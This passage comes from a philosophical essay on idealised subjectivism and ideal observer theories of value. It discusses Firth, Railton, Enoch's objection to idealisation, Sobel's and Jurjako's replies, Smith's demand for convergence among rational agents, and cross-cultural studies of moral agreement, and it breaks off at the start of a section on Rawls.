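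Firth's observer takes in everything at once, which seems to avoid the difficulty, but no normal human being has ever done that, so it is hard to say what someone who did would feel. Firth's wording also implies that an act is wrong only if every ideal observer would disapprove of it. If even one ideal observer would approve of slavery, "slavery is wrong" would be false, not merely indeterminate.

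### Whether the informed self speaks for me

A fully informed version of me may want things that are no use to me. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of a labourer with little education whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves difficult proofs. That doesn't mean the labourer would be better off working on theorems. Railton's adviser deals with this case because he considers what to want in the labourer's position.

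Rosati doubts that the adviser solves the whole problem. She thinks something can be good for a person only if it connects with what that person cares about. To understand how a tactless man hurts his friends, his adviser needs empathy, and if the man has none, he may not care what such an adviser wants for him. Norlin compares this to telling someone who hates chocolate to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate would like it. According to Shemmer, Rosati isn't sure how much force the objection has. She allows that the informed self can have authority over me if it speaks to the concerns that made me want a better view in the first place. Lonnie has good reason to listen to Lonnie-Plus because he wants to feel better, but the tactless man may have no such concern.

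In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to another of Rosati's worries, that people's ideals about what kind of person to be can conflict with their present motives. He counts those ideals among a person's motives, so the informed self starts from them too. This helps someone who wishes he were kinder, but not someone who is content to be obtuse.

Shemmer instead asks how the adviser decides what to recommend. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but that doesn't make cleaning it good for the neighbour. If my informed self wants leisure for himself and hard labour for me, we should conclude that he wishes me ill. Requiring him to be benevolent would make the account circular, because being benevolent towards me means wanting what is good for me, which is what the appeal to an adviser was supposed to explain.

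So Shemmer looks for requirements that don't mention my good. He proposes that the advice must be reasonable, and that someone I have reason to trust could in principle see the justification for my accepting it. Suppose my informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require. He now wants me to convert, though that would be unreasonable from where I stand. Shemmer's requirements limit what such an adviser may want for me, but he thinks the resulting version of Railton's view no longer matches what we ordinarily mean by a person's good. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, likewise argues that Railton's account can't achieve all its aims together.

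Circularity is easier to avoid in a theory of morality than in a theory of well-being. Firth is explaining wrongness, so he could make his observer benevolent without circularity if he had a separate account of what is good for people. But he would then be building a moral ideal into the observer, and that ideal would need its own justification.

### Who chooses the corrections

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith long regarded some form of idealised subjectivism as his best guess about value, but came to doubt that it could provide an authoritative standard. His first reason is that people's values are unsettled. If a person were like a robot programmed to make paperclips, we could idealise them by adding information and leaving the goal alone. But human desires, habits and principles conflict, and idealisation is supposed to make them coherent without a finished set of values to hold fixed.

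Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists, and you are an altruist who knows it would do this to you. Should your idealised self read it? Now you would call its effect brainwashing, but afterwards you would say it had opened your eyes. A realist can say that one of these descriptions is correct because egoism is either right or wrong. Someone who thinks your idealised attitudes determine whether egoism is right must first decide which changes in your attitudes count as improvements.

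This creates a problem of *circularity*. If your present attitudes determine the right procedure, those attitudes may conflict, and you can't be mistaken about the procedure they favour. If your idealised attitudes determine it, you already need a procedure to find out what those attitudes are. This is like choosing a voting method by holding a vote under the best voting method. Requiring that people who have gone through the procedure endorse it is too easy a test, because a cult's recruits may well endorse whatever made them recruits.

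The problem of *indeterminacy* is that Maria's problem also arises for the choice of procedure. How you would decide to reflect might depend on what you had read last, or even on the weather. Carlsmith thinks we can often tolerate this. Hardly any of your possible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so you can be confident that would be a mistake, even if those selves disagree about much else.

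Carlsmith calls the remaining problem *passivity*. Suppose you should do whatever you would do with full information, and you now have full information. If you ask what to do, the answer is whatever you would do in exactly this situation, so you still have to make the choice yourself. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by choosing, and may reject even the self they would become under ideal conditions. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, and Carlsmith's answer is that the friend needn't obey that self.

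The loop arises only if the response that counts is a choice or a judgement about value. Carlsmith acknowledges that desires can arise without our choosing them, so Brandt's smoker can find out what she still wants without first deciding what she ought to want. But if people may overrule their ideal selves, as Carlsmith concludes, then so may the slaveholder, which is awkward for anyone who hoped that idealisation would show him to be wrong. Firth avoids this consequence because his theory does not allow the slaveholder to overrule the ideal observer's verdict.

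## Justifying the corrections without assuming independent moral facts

A realist can prefer an informed and impartial judge's reactions to a slaveholder's because the judge is better at detecting wrongs. Firth thinks the judge's reactions constitute the wrong, so he needs some other reason to prefer them.

### Enoch's watch

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, makes this demand of every theory on which idealised responses constitute normative facts, whether about morality, reasons or a person's good. He starts with the example of checking your watch's battery when you want to know the time, which makes sense because a weak battery can make the watch run slow. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, the watch could never be slow, and charging the battery couldn't make it more accurate.

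His argument runs roughly like this:

1. The natural reason to correct a procedure is that correcting it makes it better at finding an answer that doesn't depend on it.
2. If our responses make things right or good, there is no such answer for the corrected responses to find.
3. So anyone who holds such a theory needs a different reason to correct our responses.
4. The other reasons on offer fail.
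5. So the corrections are ad hoc, and theorists add them only because uncorrected responses give the wrong verdicts.

A theory that relies on actual attitudes implies that contented slaveholders are right, so dropping the corrections doesn't solve the problem. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth step, and Enoch goes through the other reasons he finds in the literature.

A theorist could say that the corrections are justified because they yield the right verdicts. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that they do, but thinks a theory needs more in its favour, since many different theories could match the same verdicts. An ideal prophet, for example, would foretell every event correctly, so it will rain tomorrow if and only if she would predict rain. A theory on which her predictions make it rain would never give a wrong forecast, but it would still be a bad theory of rain.

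David Lewis appealed instead to how we justify our judgements about value. When we can't tell whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust our desires more once we have. Enoch thinks the best explanation of this habit is that people believe, rightly or wrongly, in an independent fact about value that imagination helps them find. Likewise, if people consulted the ideal prophet before every picnic, we would take them to think that she knew about the rain, not that she caused it.

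Finally, a theorist can admit that our ordinary practice assumes independent values, say there are none, and propose that we keep the useful parts of the practice. Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't apply to openly revisionary theories of this kind, though they may have other problems. This concession is large because, as Sobel points out, Lewis, Brandt, Railton and Williams all presented their theories as revisionary in roughly this way.

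Jurjako defends the revisionary route by comparing reasons with colours. Grass seems green in itself, but the science of vision may persuade us that being green consists in looking a certain way to ordinary perceivers in normal light. We would then have good reason to specify the perceivers and the light, even though no colour exists apart from perception. Attila Tanyi, a critic Jurjako is replying to, objects that little of importance changes when we revise our view of colour, whereas reasons might stop being reasons if nothing independent of us grounded them.

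The word "normal" is also a problem. Daylight counts as normal light because people mostly look at things in daylight. By that standard, the normal conditions for judging slavery in a slaveholding society would include having grown up there. A theory of morality needs conditions that are *better* than the usual ones, and the comparison with colour doesn't explain what makes conditions better.

Jurjako's second route is to deny that ordinary talk about reasons assumes independent facts. He cites the surveys in which many people don't seem to be objectivists, and adds that even if the surveys are neutral, Enoch loses his support for claiming that our practice presupposes objectivity. On either route, he thinks the main point of idealising is to separate what seems to be a reason from what is one, so that people can be mistaken about their reasons. This explains why a theory needs some correction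 but not which one, because people could also be mistaken about their reasons if those depended on what they would want after a good night's sleep.

### Wanting the thing itself

Sobel thinks Enoch has overlooked the obvious reason for giving people more information. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, you might have her cleanse her palate between tastes, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first flavour. You could run the test double-blind, without any idea which flavour ought to win. These precautions are there to ensure that she is reacting to the ice cream itself, not to steer her towards a flavour that is best whatever she thinks of it.

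The independent facts in this example are about what each flavour is like to eat, and a subjectivist can accept those without accepting independent facts about value. Sobel thinks the same is true of choosing a career or a marriage. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, wrote that the desires that matter are those a person would have with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting the thing would be like. Sobel argues that if you want something only because you have a false picture of it, your desire is for the thing as you imagine it, while an informed desire is more "genuinely for" its object. So it is natural for a subjectivist, who thinks that wanting a thing is what makes it good for you, to count the desires that are for the thing as it really is.

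He also doubts that anybody chose full information to rig the verdicts. Critics often complain that we can't know what a fully informed person would want, and someone rigging the verdicts would have picked a more predictable judge. This is a fair point about motives, but a theory can lack a good rationale whatever its inventors intended.

Enoch argues that subjectivists ought to start from actual desires. Railton wants a person's good to suit that person and not be alien to him, and Williams wants reasons to be able to explain what people do. Enoch says these concerns are about people as they actually are. He admits that if subjectivists had no special reason to start from actual desires, the better verdicts of idealised theories would be reason enough to idealise. Whether those verdicts are enough therefore depends largely on whether actual desires are the natural starting point.

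Sobel argues that the desires we would form with more information aren't alien to us. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and a visitor would be very odd to refuse because the desires he formed after hearing the answer would be alien to him. Some of our actual desires do feel alien to us, such as an addict's craving for a drug he wishes he didn't want. Williams also didn't require that a reason actually move anyone, since he wanted to allow that people sometimes fail to act on their reasons.

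Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that the problem remains. He still objects that philosophers who build normative facts out of our responses rarely count all our actual responses, and privilege some of them. He might reasonably think that Sobel hasn't fully explained this privilege. Sobel admits that, in the ordinary sense, a misinformed person does want the thing she has misunderstood. Sobel therefore can't say that her uninformed desire is for something else entirely, only that it is less genuinely for its object, and a critic can ask why the more genuine desire should determine what is good for her.

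Desires that a person doesn't yet have are a harder case. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, so there is no mistaken desire to correct. Sobel could say that her indifference is also a reaction to a poor idea of pineapple, which seems right. But then the theory does more than sort her actual desires into genuine and less genuine ones. It also gives authority to a desire she would acquire. The example of the visitor who asks the locals about restaurants supports this better than the idea of wanting the thing itself does.

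The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks both sides have failed to distinguish different jobs that idealisation can do in a subjectivist theory. He holds that the central idea of subjectivism does require idealised attitudes, but not the kind of idealisation that most subjectivists favour. One job might be to add facts to a person's mind and see what she wants afterwards. Another might be to work out what she already values, given that her attitudes at any moment are confused and incomplete. The second job is more like interpreting someone than improving her, and a subjectivist can explain why it matters without an independent standard of value. But it would do little to correct a slaveholder whose values are already clear and settled.

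### Parfit's charge of incoherence

Parfit turned a similar worry into an argument that idealised subjectivism contradicts itself. As Jurjako presents it, the argument concerns reasons in general and goes roughly like this:

1. According to idealised subjectivists, we have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil the aims we would have if we knew and had rationally considered all the relevant facts.
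2. They also think that before an important decision we should try to learn about the possible outcomes, so that our aims are better informed.
3. Both claims can be true only if outcomes have features that give us reasons to want them or to want to avoid them.
4. Subjectivists can't accept such reasons, because they think that all reasons come from our desires or aims.
5. So their position is incoherent.

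Suppose Elena has a job offer in a foreign city and spends a week reading about its rents, winters and schools. Parfit would say the reading is worthwhile because long, dark winters are a reason not to want the job. On his view, if the winters gave her no reason either way, it wouldn't matter whether she knew about them.

Jurjako replies that subjectivists can accept a version of the third claim. The winters may give Elena a reason, but only because of how she would respond to them if informed and rational. Someone who loves snow would have a reason to want the same job. Sobel, in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, thinks his answer to Enoch also defeats this argument, since Elena reads about the city so that she will desire the actual city rather than an imaginary one. That seems enough to answer the charge of incoherence. People read menus carefully without assuming that some dishes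 are worth wanting regardless of anyone's tastes. Parfit used the word "decisive" only for a different argument against subjectivism, about our reasons to avoid future agony.

A realist can still ask why anyone should accept the first claim. Jurjako suggests that people would accept it if they reflected rationally on what reasons are. He sees that this looks circular, because it uses rational reflection to establish the authority of rational reflection. He replies that the reflection takes place within naturalism, which he thinks favours subjectivism. But his defence of idealisation can then persuade only people who already agree that naturalism favours subjectivism, and naturalist realists do not agree.

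### Whether desires need correcting at all

A subjectivist who finds all this too complicated could leave people's desires uncorrected. Reitsma (2026) recommends this in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, a critique of Jurjako's book on reasons. On his simpler theory, a person's basic desires give her reasons, which carry over to whatever would in fact satisfy those desires.

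Reitsma tests the theory on Williams's drinker, whom he calls Sippy. Sippy wants a gin and tonic but is holding a glass of petrol. He has no reason to drink from the glass, because petrol won't satisfy a desire for gin, and we don't have to ask what he would want if he knew. Reitsma says we are tempted to bring in a better-informed Sippy only if we confuse what it is advisable to do, which depends on the facts, with how well someone reasons, which depends on what he could have known. Sippy reasons perfectly well, since waiters almost never serve petrol, but it isn't advisable for him to drink. The same is true of a traveller in a hurry who takes the shortest road with no way of knowing that it is flooded.

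Reitsma also argues that idealising a person can change his desires in ways that have nothing to do with his reasons. He quotes Donald Hubin's example of a man who, because of a quirk of his physiology, would want to put pebbles in his navel if he learned some facts about number theory. If Sippy thought hard about dishonest waiters, he might become too frightened ever to order in a bar again, but that is a poor argument that he has no reason to get himself a real gin and tonic now.

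In reply, Jurjako treats the ideal self as an adviser, like Railton's, and not as a model to imitate. In an example he borrows from Michael Smith, a man loses a squash game so badly that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. His rational self would feel no such rage and would go over to shake hands. If the angry man tried to do the same, he might hit his opponent, so his rational self would advise him to leave the court. A sensible adviser could likewise take account of Sippy's taste for gin without sharing the fright. Jurjako suspects that Reitsma is idealising without noticing, because it is hard to define "advisable" except as what a rational and better-informed person would advise.

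Reitsma has the stronger argument about Sippy. The petrol makes drinking a bad idea whether or not anyone can advise against it, and a good adviser would advise against it *because* of the petrol. Jurjako adds that his theory doesn't require people to go through reasoning that would transform their desires, even hypothetically. But the less idealisation changes what people want, the less his theory differs from the simpler one. The simpler theory can even handle the ice cream test, if the taster had always wanted a flavour she would enjoy and was only finding out which one that was.

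Reitsma and Jurjako disagree mainly about basic desires. Reitsma thinks that a basic desire gives a person a reason by default, and that only considerations based on her other desires can take it away. Jurjako sees no reason to give any set of desires this status, since people revise even their deepest desires when they reflect, partly in light of their ideals. If a slaveholder enjoys mastery for its own sake and none of his other desires conflict with it, then on Reitsma's theory he has a reason to go on owning people. On Jurjako's theory, he might lose that reason by reflecting, though this isn't guaranteed.

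The simpler theory also needs a rationale. Sobel reports that Enoch put the same question to Hubin, who also relies on desires people actually have for their own sake. Enoch asked why those desires should count when others don't. Subjectivists can plausibly answer that we want the means to an end only for the sake of the end. But an addict's craving isn't a desire for a means to anything, so subjectivists still have to say whether it counts.

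### Why the judge must be impartial

Sobel defends idealisation only for theories of a person's good, though he thinks the defence extends easily to reasons. He says that if Enoch's objection fails there, it fails as a general objection, since Enoch aimed it at all idealising theories. That is correct, but a theory of right and wrong may need corrections that a theory of well-being doesn't. Firth's observer, for example, is impartial as well as informed, and the idea that a desire should be for the thing itself supports some of the observer's traits much better than others.

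| Correction | Does it help the judge respond to the act as it really is? |
|---|---|
| Knowing the non-moral facts | Yes, where the facts show what the act is or does |
| Imagining vividly what the act is like for everyone affected | Yes |
| Being free of anger and love towards particular people | Sometimes: anger can distort our picture of someone, but love can also make it clearer |
| Reacting in the same way to similar cases | Not necessarily: someone can see two similar cases clearly and still react differently |
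| Having no personal stake | Not in itself: a person can know exactly what he stands to gain |

Self-interest often distorts people's beliefs, and better information can correct those beliefs. But a slaveholder might have no illusions about slavery, vividly picture what it is like for the people he owns, and still prefer his income. His preference would be for slavery as it really is. The ice cream test gives us no reason to replace that preference with a stranger's, just as it gives us no reason to replace the taster's favourite flavour with the one most people like.

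If we require impartiality only because partial judges approve of slavery, we are justifying the requirement by appealing to the right verdict about slavery. Enoch called this rationale ad hoc, and it is also circular.

A better answer is that moral disapproval is impartial by its nature. If I object to a theft only because the bicycle was mine, I am merely angry with the thief. To disapprove morally, I have to be ready to object whoever owned it. On this view, a philosopher who asks what an impartial judge would disapprove of has picked out the attitude that moral words express, and hasn't assumed any independent moral facts. This is a good reply to the charge that impartiality is ad hoc, but the slaveholder can still agree that slavery is wrong in this sense and ask why he should care more about impartial disapproval than about his income.

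The most careful defences of idealisation may well succeed for a person's good and for reasons, but they don't explain why an impartial judge should have authority over someone who isn't impartial. Sobel notes that many subjectivists accept that whether people have reason to be moral depends on what they happen to care about. Julia Markovits argued in *Moral Reason* that immoral action is necessarily incoherent or inconsistent, and Sobel argued against her in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?* (2016). Jurjako says that moral reasons aren't his main concern. He expects that most people would find it reasonable to follow widely shared moral norms most of the time, but not that every rational person would.

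The revisionary route looks more promising for morality than it does for ice cream. People already discount the moral opinions of anyone who stands to profit, and a theorist could keep that habit while denying that it helps us find independent truths. She would need another justification for it, and one possibility is that it helps people with conflicting interests settle disputes. Two neighbours who disagree about a fence may choose an arbitrator with no connection to either of them, even if there is no right place for the fence until the arbitrator decides. They have a reason to want someone impartial, because neither would accept a decision by the other's brother.

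This rationale doesn't assume independent moral facts, but it works best between people who need each other's agreement. A slaveholder who can get what he wants by force has little reason to accept an arbitrator. If we insist that he still owes the people he enslaves a fair hearing, we rely on a moral claim about fairness, and anyone who defends an attitude-dependent account has to explain whose endorsement makes that claim true.

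## Checking whether corrected attitudes would agree

Even if Firth can justify making his observers informed and impartial, they might still disagree. On his theory, moral truth is the same for everyone only if every ideal observer would react to an act the same way. But two people can know all the same facts, have nothing to gain, and still differ over how much honesty matters compared with kindness.

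### A divided panel

Suppose a dying man asks his daughter whether his estranged son has forgiven him. The son hasn't, but she could lie and say he has. If 70 out of 100 ideal observers disapprove of the lie and 30 approve, whether lying would be wrong depends on how the theory combines their reactions.

| Rule | Verdict on the lie | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| An act is wrong only if every observer disapproves | Not wrong | A single dissenter is enough to stop any act from being wrong |
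| An act is wrong if most observers disapprove | Wrong | The verdict depends on who is on the panel |
| An act is wrong relative to each observer who disapproves | Wrong relative to 70, not wrong relative to 30 | There is no single answer for the daughter |

Firth's wording implies the first rule, which favours the daughter even though it looks cautious. If an act were instead permissible only when every observer approved, the same panel would condemn her. A theorist could treat the two sides equally by calling any split verdict indeterminate, as with Maria's choice between the monastery and the ward. But then the theory would give no answer to any question on which even one ideal observer disagreed with the rest.

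The majority rule nearly always gives an answer, but it isn't clear who should get a vote. If 41 more observers joined the panel and all approved of the lie, the lie would stop being wrong, by 71 votes to 70. Since the observers are imaginary, we can add as many who approve or disapprove as we like.

Majorities can also contradict themselves when no individual does. Suppose each observer thinks exactly one of the daughter's options is permissible. Of these observers, 35 think she may tell the truth, 35 think she may change the subject, and 30 think she may lie. Then 70 think lying is wrong, 65 think telling the truth is wrong, and 65 think changing the subject is wrong. By majority vote, everything she could do is wrong, although every observer thinks one of her options is permissible.

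The relative rule avoids both problems, but the daughter still has to decide which observer to follow. If she should follow the observer she herself would become under ideal conditions, the lie could be wrong for her but permissible for her sister at the same bedside.

### Smith's demand for agreement

In his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith argued that people have normative reasons only if all fully rational people would want the same things. If fully rational people would disagree, then on his view nobody has any normative reasons. Smith defined a fully rational person, without specifying what she should want, as someone who has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, imagines her options properly, and has coherent desires.

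In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith looks back on the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Desires that are arbitrary can't justify what we do.
2. A person's desires can be informed and coherent and still be arbitrary, because another person's equally coherent desires might be quite different.
3. To avoid being arbitrary, a desire must be one that every fully rational being would have.
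4. So there are normative reasons only if fully rational beings would converge on the same desires.

Smith uses "every" to mean every *possible* being. He imagines a world in which everybody wants only for there to be as much pleasure as possible. They agree only by accident, and in another possible world everybody might want something else. If agreement within each world were enough, the moral facts would vary from world to world, which he counts as a kind of relativism.

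Smith's view allows people to like different things. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that anyone who preferred wine would have a reason to go to a good wine bar. In effect, he treats a person's tastes as part of her circumstances, and says that rational people would agree about what to do in those circumstances.

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, praises this treatment of taste but points out how much agreement it still requires. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, which makes his dislike a taste. Gibbard also opposes cruelty, and he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be, which makes his opposition an *ideal*. Smith's convergence would require all rational people to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then to share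 the same ideals, including personal ones that have little to do with morality. For example, some people want to dress fashionably even if they stop caring about fashion, but don't think that anyone who disagrees is irrational.

### Why Sobel rejects both of Smith's claims

Smith made two claims, that reasons require convergence and that we can be fairly confident it would happen. Sobel rejects both.

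One of Smith's arguments for the first claim was that without convergence, people who seem to disagree about reasons would be talking about different things, because each would mean reasons for themselves. Sobel replies that both can be talking about reasons for the same person. If two people disagree about whether Anna has a reason to get divorced, then on a view like Williams's they disagree about what she would want after sound deliberation, and one of them is wrong.

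Sobel also thinks that arbitrary desires can give people reasons. He could be perfectly rational without preferring chocolate ice cream to vanilla, but he thinks his preference still gives him a reason to choose chocolate. On Smith's view, if rational beings failed to converge, Sobel would have no reason to choose the flavour he likes, or even to avoid pain, which he finds hard to take seriously. Smith could retreat to the claim that there is a reason for a *particular* act only if all rational beings would want it done in those circumstances. Sobel rejects this claim too, but under it, at least, a dispute about deathbed lies couldn't remove anyone's reason to avoid pain.

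Even this weaker claim requires unanimity among fully rational people. If a single fully rational criminal would have no desire to spare his victims, then by Smith's standard nobody has a moral reason to spare them. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* calls Smith's condition "deceptively strong" for this reason, and argues that Smith has no adequate reply to Harman's example of a successful criminal.

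Sobel seems right that a person can have reasons that other rational people wouldn't share. But his best examples are about ice cream and pain, and most people don't think of wrongness the way they think of flavours. Sobel allows that, without convergence, there may be no moral reasons that apply to all rational agents as such. So his reply explains how people can have reasons despite disagreement, but it doesn't show that one morality applies to everyone.

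The second claim, that convergence is likely, rests partly on history. Smith pointed out that moral argument often ends in agreement, and that people have settled disputes, such as the one over slavery, that once looked as hopeless as today's. He thought the best explanation was that people were converging on moral truths that are far from obvious.

Sobel replies that agreement reached by argument in the past is often poor evidence about what rational people would think. The arguments often contained factual and logical mistakes. They often persuaded people who were in no position to object, or who already shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing. Some succeeded because the speaker was persuasive for reasons unrelated to the argument, and much of the agreement depended on religious authority. Smith needs historical cases in which very different cultures came to agree *because* of good reasoning.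 The end of slavery is an uncertain case, since in the United States it took a civil war.

Smith now accepts that his 1994 argument for convergence failed. He illustrates the problem with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on those of the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each examines the other's premises, finds what he considers good grounds for rejecting them, and makes his own views as coherent as he can. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon doesn't, so if both are ideal reasoners, ideal reasoners don't always converge. To say that one of them isn't an ideal reasoner, Smith would have to explain which premises a good reasoner starts from, and he can't say "the ones that ideal reasoners would agree on" without assuming what he is trying to prove. In 1994 he had tried to rule out people guilty of group-think or intellectual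 arrogance, but he now thinks he couldn't define either without assuming which conclusions were right. He still hopes to show that all agents have the same moral obligations, but by starting from what it is to be an agent.

### What people in different societies agree about

Anthropologists can't test whether ideal observers would agree, but they can measure how much actual people do. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) read 3,460 paragraphs from written accounts of 60 societies in six regions of the world. They recorded whether people in each society treated seven kinds of cooperation as morally good or bad: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property.

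"Is It Good to Cooperate?" reports 962 judgements of cooperative behaviour from 60 societies, and in 961 of them people treated the behaviour as good. The exception came from the Chuuk, some of whom admired a person who stole openly because it showed he wasn't intimidated, though seven other ethnographic paragraphs about the Chuuk supported respect for property. The evidence was thinner for some values than for others. Respect for property appeared in 54 societies and helping family in 47, but dividing disputed resources appeared in only 9.

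The coding was generous. A paragraph that merely mentioned "property rights" counted as evidence that people thought respecting property was good. A third reader, who didn't know the hypothesis, at first agreed only moderately with the two authors who had coded all the paragraphs. But they disagreed only about whether a paragraph expressed approval at all, never about whether it expressed approval or disapproval. Better coding probably wouldn't reveal many societies that despise courage or think people should neglect their children.

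People can agree on all seven values and still disagree about slavery. A slaveholder respects property and thinks that he owns people. Curry and colleagues noticed that societies varied considerably in who could own what, including whether people could own each other. They couldn't measure how societies rank the seven values, but they had the impression that some put family before the group and others put the group first. Similarly, all 100 observers at the deathbed might value both honesty and kindness and disagree only about which matters more in this case.

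Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, found that societies differ in how much intentions affect moral judgment. Many psychologists had assumed that the role of intentions was universal. The researchers told stories to 322 people in eight small-scale societies, such as hunter-gatherers and herders, and two Western communities, Los Angeles and rural Storozhnitsa. In the stories, a man hit someone, poisoned a village well, took another person's bag or broke a food taboo. Sometimes he acted deliberately or had a motive for the act, and sometimes it was an accident or he had a motive not to do it. Participants rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, how much he should be punished or rewarded, and what others would think of him.

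Across all ten societies, the odds of a judgement one point harsher were about five times as high when the act was deliberate or motivated. They were 20 times as high for theft, 7 times for poisoning and only 1.5 times for the food taboo. But intentions mattered most in the two Western societies, and made no significant overall difference among the Himba or in Yasawa, in the Pacific.

This could be a deep moral disagreement. Perhaps people in Yasawa think you should answer for the harm you cause whether or not you meant it, as the law does in Los Angeles when it punishes drivers for speeding. The disagreement could also be shallower, because people in some Pacific societies discourage speculation about why others act as they do. Participants may have cared about motives but thought it improper, or impossible, to judge them. Circumstances did affect people's judgments, even where intentions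 seemed not to. In other stories, people in virtually every society, including Yasawa, largely excused a man who hit someone in self-defence or to get at a bucket he needed to put out a fire.

### Explaining disagreement away

Disagreement among actual people is not by itself a problem for Firth's theory, which allows whole societies to be wrong. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, makes a similar point in defense of realism, arguing that the ancient Greeks, who accepted slavery, may have been mistaken.

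The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) gives several such explanations of moral disagreement. People who disagree about the death penalty may really disagree about its effects. Different rules about polygamy, like different rules about which side of the road to drive on, may follow from one principle applied in different conditions. Self-interest also leads people to reject moral views that condemn what they want to do. Parfit suggested that religion long held back moral reasoning, so it is too early to give up hope of agreement. Sobel notes that this explanation is awkward for Smith, because if religion distorted past moral argument, the agreements reached through that argument are weaker evidence of convergence.

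Experiments have found some of these influences. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* found that people tend to condemn a wrong less severely if it happened far away or long ago, or if a local authority says it was acceptable. A disinterested observer wouldn't care how far she was from a slave auction. Correcting everyone's attitudes for distance would probably remove some disagreements between people in different places.

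The most important disagreements here are those that would remain under ideal conditions, which philosophers call *radical* disagreements. Richard Brandt, who later devised cognitive psychotherapy, thought he had found some in his 1954 study of the Hopi, a Native American people. He reported that they differed from white Americans in basic moral attitudes, and he didn't think different factual beliefs could explain this. The Hopi are also among the 60 societies in the cooperation study, and like the others they approve of several kinds of cooperation. Both findings can be true, because people can agree about cooperation and differ in other basic attitudes. But Brandt's conclusion depends on his having found every relevant difference in belief, which is hard to establish in any culture.

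John Doris and Alexandra Plakias rely on a better-known case from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen. Certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. Nisbett and Cohen attribute this to a "culture of honour" in the South, which permits a harsh response even to a minor insult. Many early settlers there came from herding societies, such as those in Scotland, where a reputation for violent revenge helped protect a man's cattle. Doris and Plakias argue that the difference between North and South would plausibly survive under ideal conditions, since neither side seems ignorant of the facts or obviously biased.

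They are right to be tentative about this. The philosopher David Brink counts a failure to think systematically about one's moral beliefs as a defect, and nothing in Nisbett and Cohen's evidence shows that Southerners and Northerners still disagree after thinking systematically about theirs. Nisbett and Cohen's explanation also gives some reason to expect attitudes to change. Suppose a man learns that he is ready to fight over insults because his ancestors had to guard cattle, though he owns none himself. Brandt's procedure would have him think about this vividly and repeatedly. He might stop caring about insults, or he might decide that honour matters to him whatever its origin.

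*What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* describes honour instead as a system of rules for competing over prestige. On this account, honour cultures differ from liberal ones more deeply than Nisbett and Cohen suggest, which helps Doris and Plakias. But the article also says that honour's principles remain plausible in certain contexts, and that this supports pluralism rather than antirealism. Firth could adapt this suggestion and say that perhaps all ideal observers would approve of some honour rules among herders who have no police, and disapprove of the same rules in a modern city. That would be one morality applied to different circumstances. This reply wouldn't help if ideal observers disagreed about the same case, such as whether an insult in the city deserved a punch.

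Explanations of this kind are often convincing one at a time, but together they make it hard to test whether corrected attitudes would agree. Whenever two groups disagree, someone who expects convergence can look for another defect in one of them. To prevent this, we would need a list of defects settled beforehand, and philosophers don't agree on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of emotion, which many people think distorts moral judgement and others think helps us to see what matters. Firth's observer doesn't feel anger or love towards particular people, so Firth would discount a disagreement that arose from those feelings. A theorist who thought that love improves moral judgement would count the same disagreement as one that survives correction. Whether a disagreement is radical therefore depends partly on the theory we are using it to test.

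### From human agreement to ideal agreement

None of these studies observed anyone's idealised attitudes. The people in them had ordinary knowledge and loyalties, so their disagreements might disappear if they knew more, but so might their agreements. For example, two neighbours may both accept slavery because neither has thought about it, then disagree once they do.

In a more direct experiment, researchers would record people's moral views, give them relevant facts, let them argue, and check whether their views moved closer together. If this happened on many topics and among people from very different cultures, it would support Smith's optimism. But people also come to agree because they defer to a confident speaker or want the discussion to end, so the researchers would have to show that the arguments caused the agreement. If the participants still disagreed, an optimist could say that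 they needed more information or time, though professional moral philosophers have had much more of both and still disagree about utilitarianism.

Smith needed agreement among all rational beings, so even perfect agreement among informed human beings would fall far short. As Sobel says, counting only actual people would let us "make ourselves right by killing dissenters". Human beings also have a shared history that other rational beings might lack. Curry and colleagues think people everywhere value cooperation because they face the same problems of living together, and have evolved and invented similar solutions. To the extent that this explains human agreement, the agreement gives us no reason to expect the same values in intelligent creatures that live alone and need nothing from one another.

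Firth needs less agreement than Smith, because his observers are "otherwise normal", which he could take to mean normal for a human being. Evidence about human agreement would then bear directly on his theory. But suppose there were rational creatures descended from lions, whose fully informed and impartial ideal observers approved of killing another male's cubs. Firth would have to say either that human observers determine what is wrong for these creatures too, or that killing the cubs is wrong for us and permissible for them.

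## Building moral principles from hypothetical agreement

Firth has to assume that his ideal observers would react alike. But people who want different things can still agree on shared rules, as a tidy flatmate and a messy one do when they settle on a cleaning rota. Some philosophers therefore hold that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that people with different aims could accept together. Milo's appeal to contractors is one example. The best-known versions come from the American philosophers John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon.

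### Rawls's fair choice

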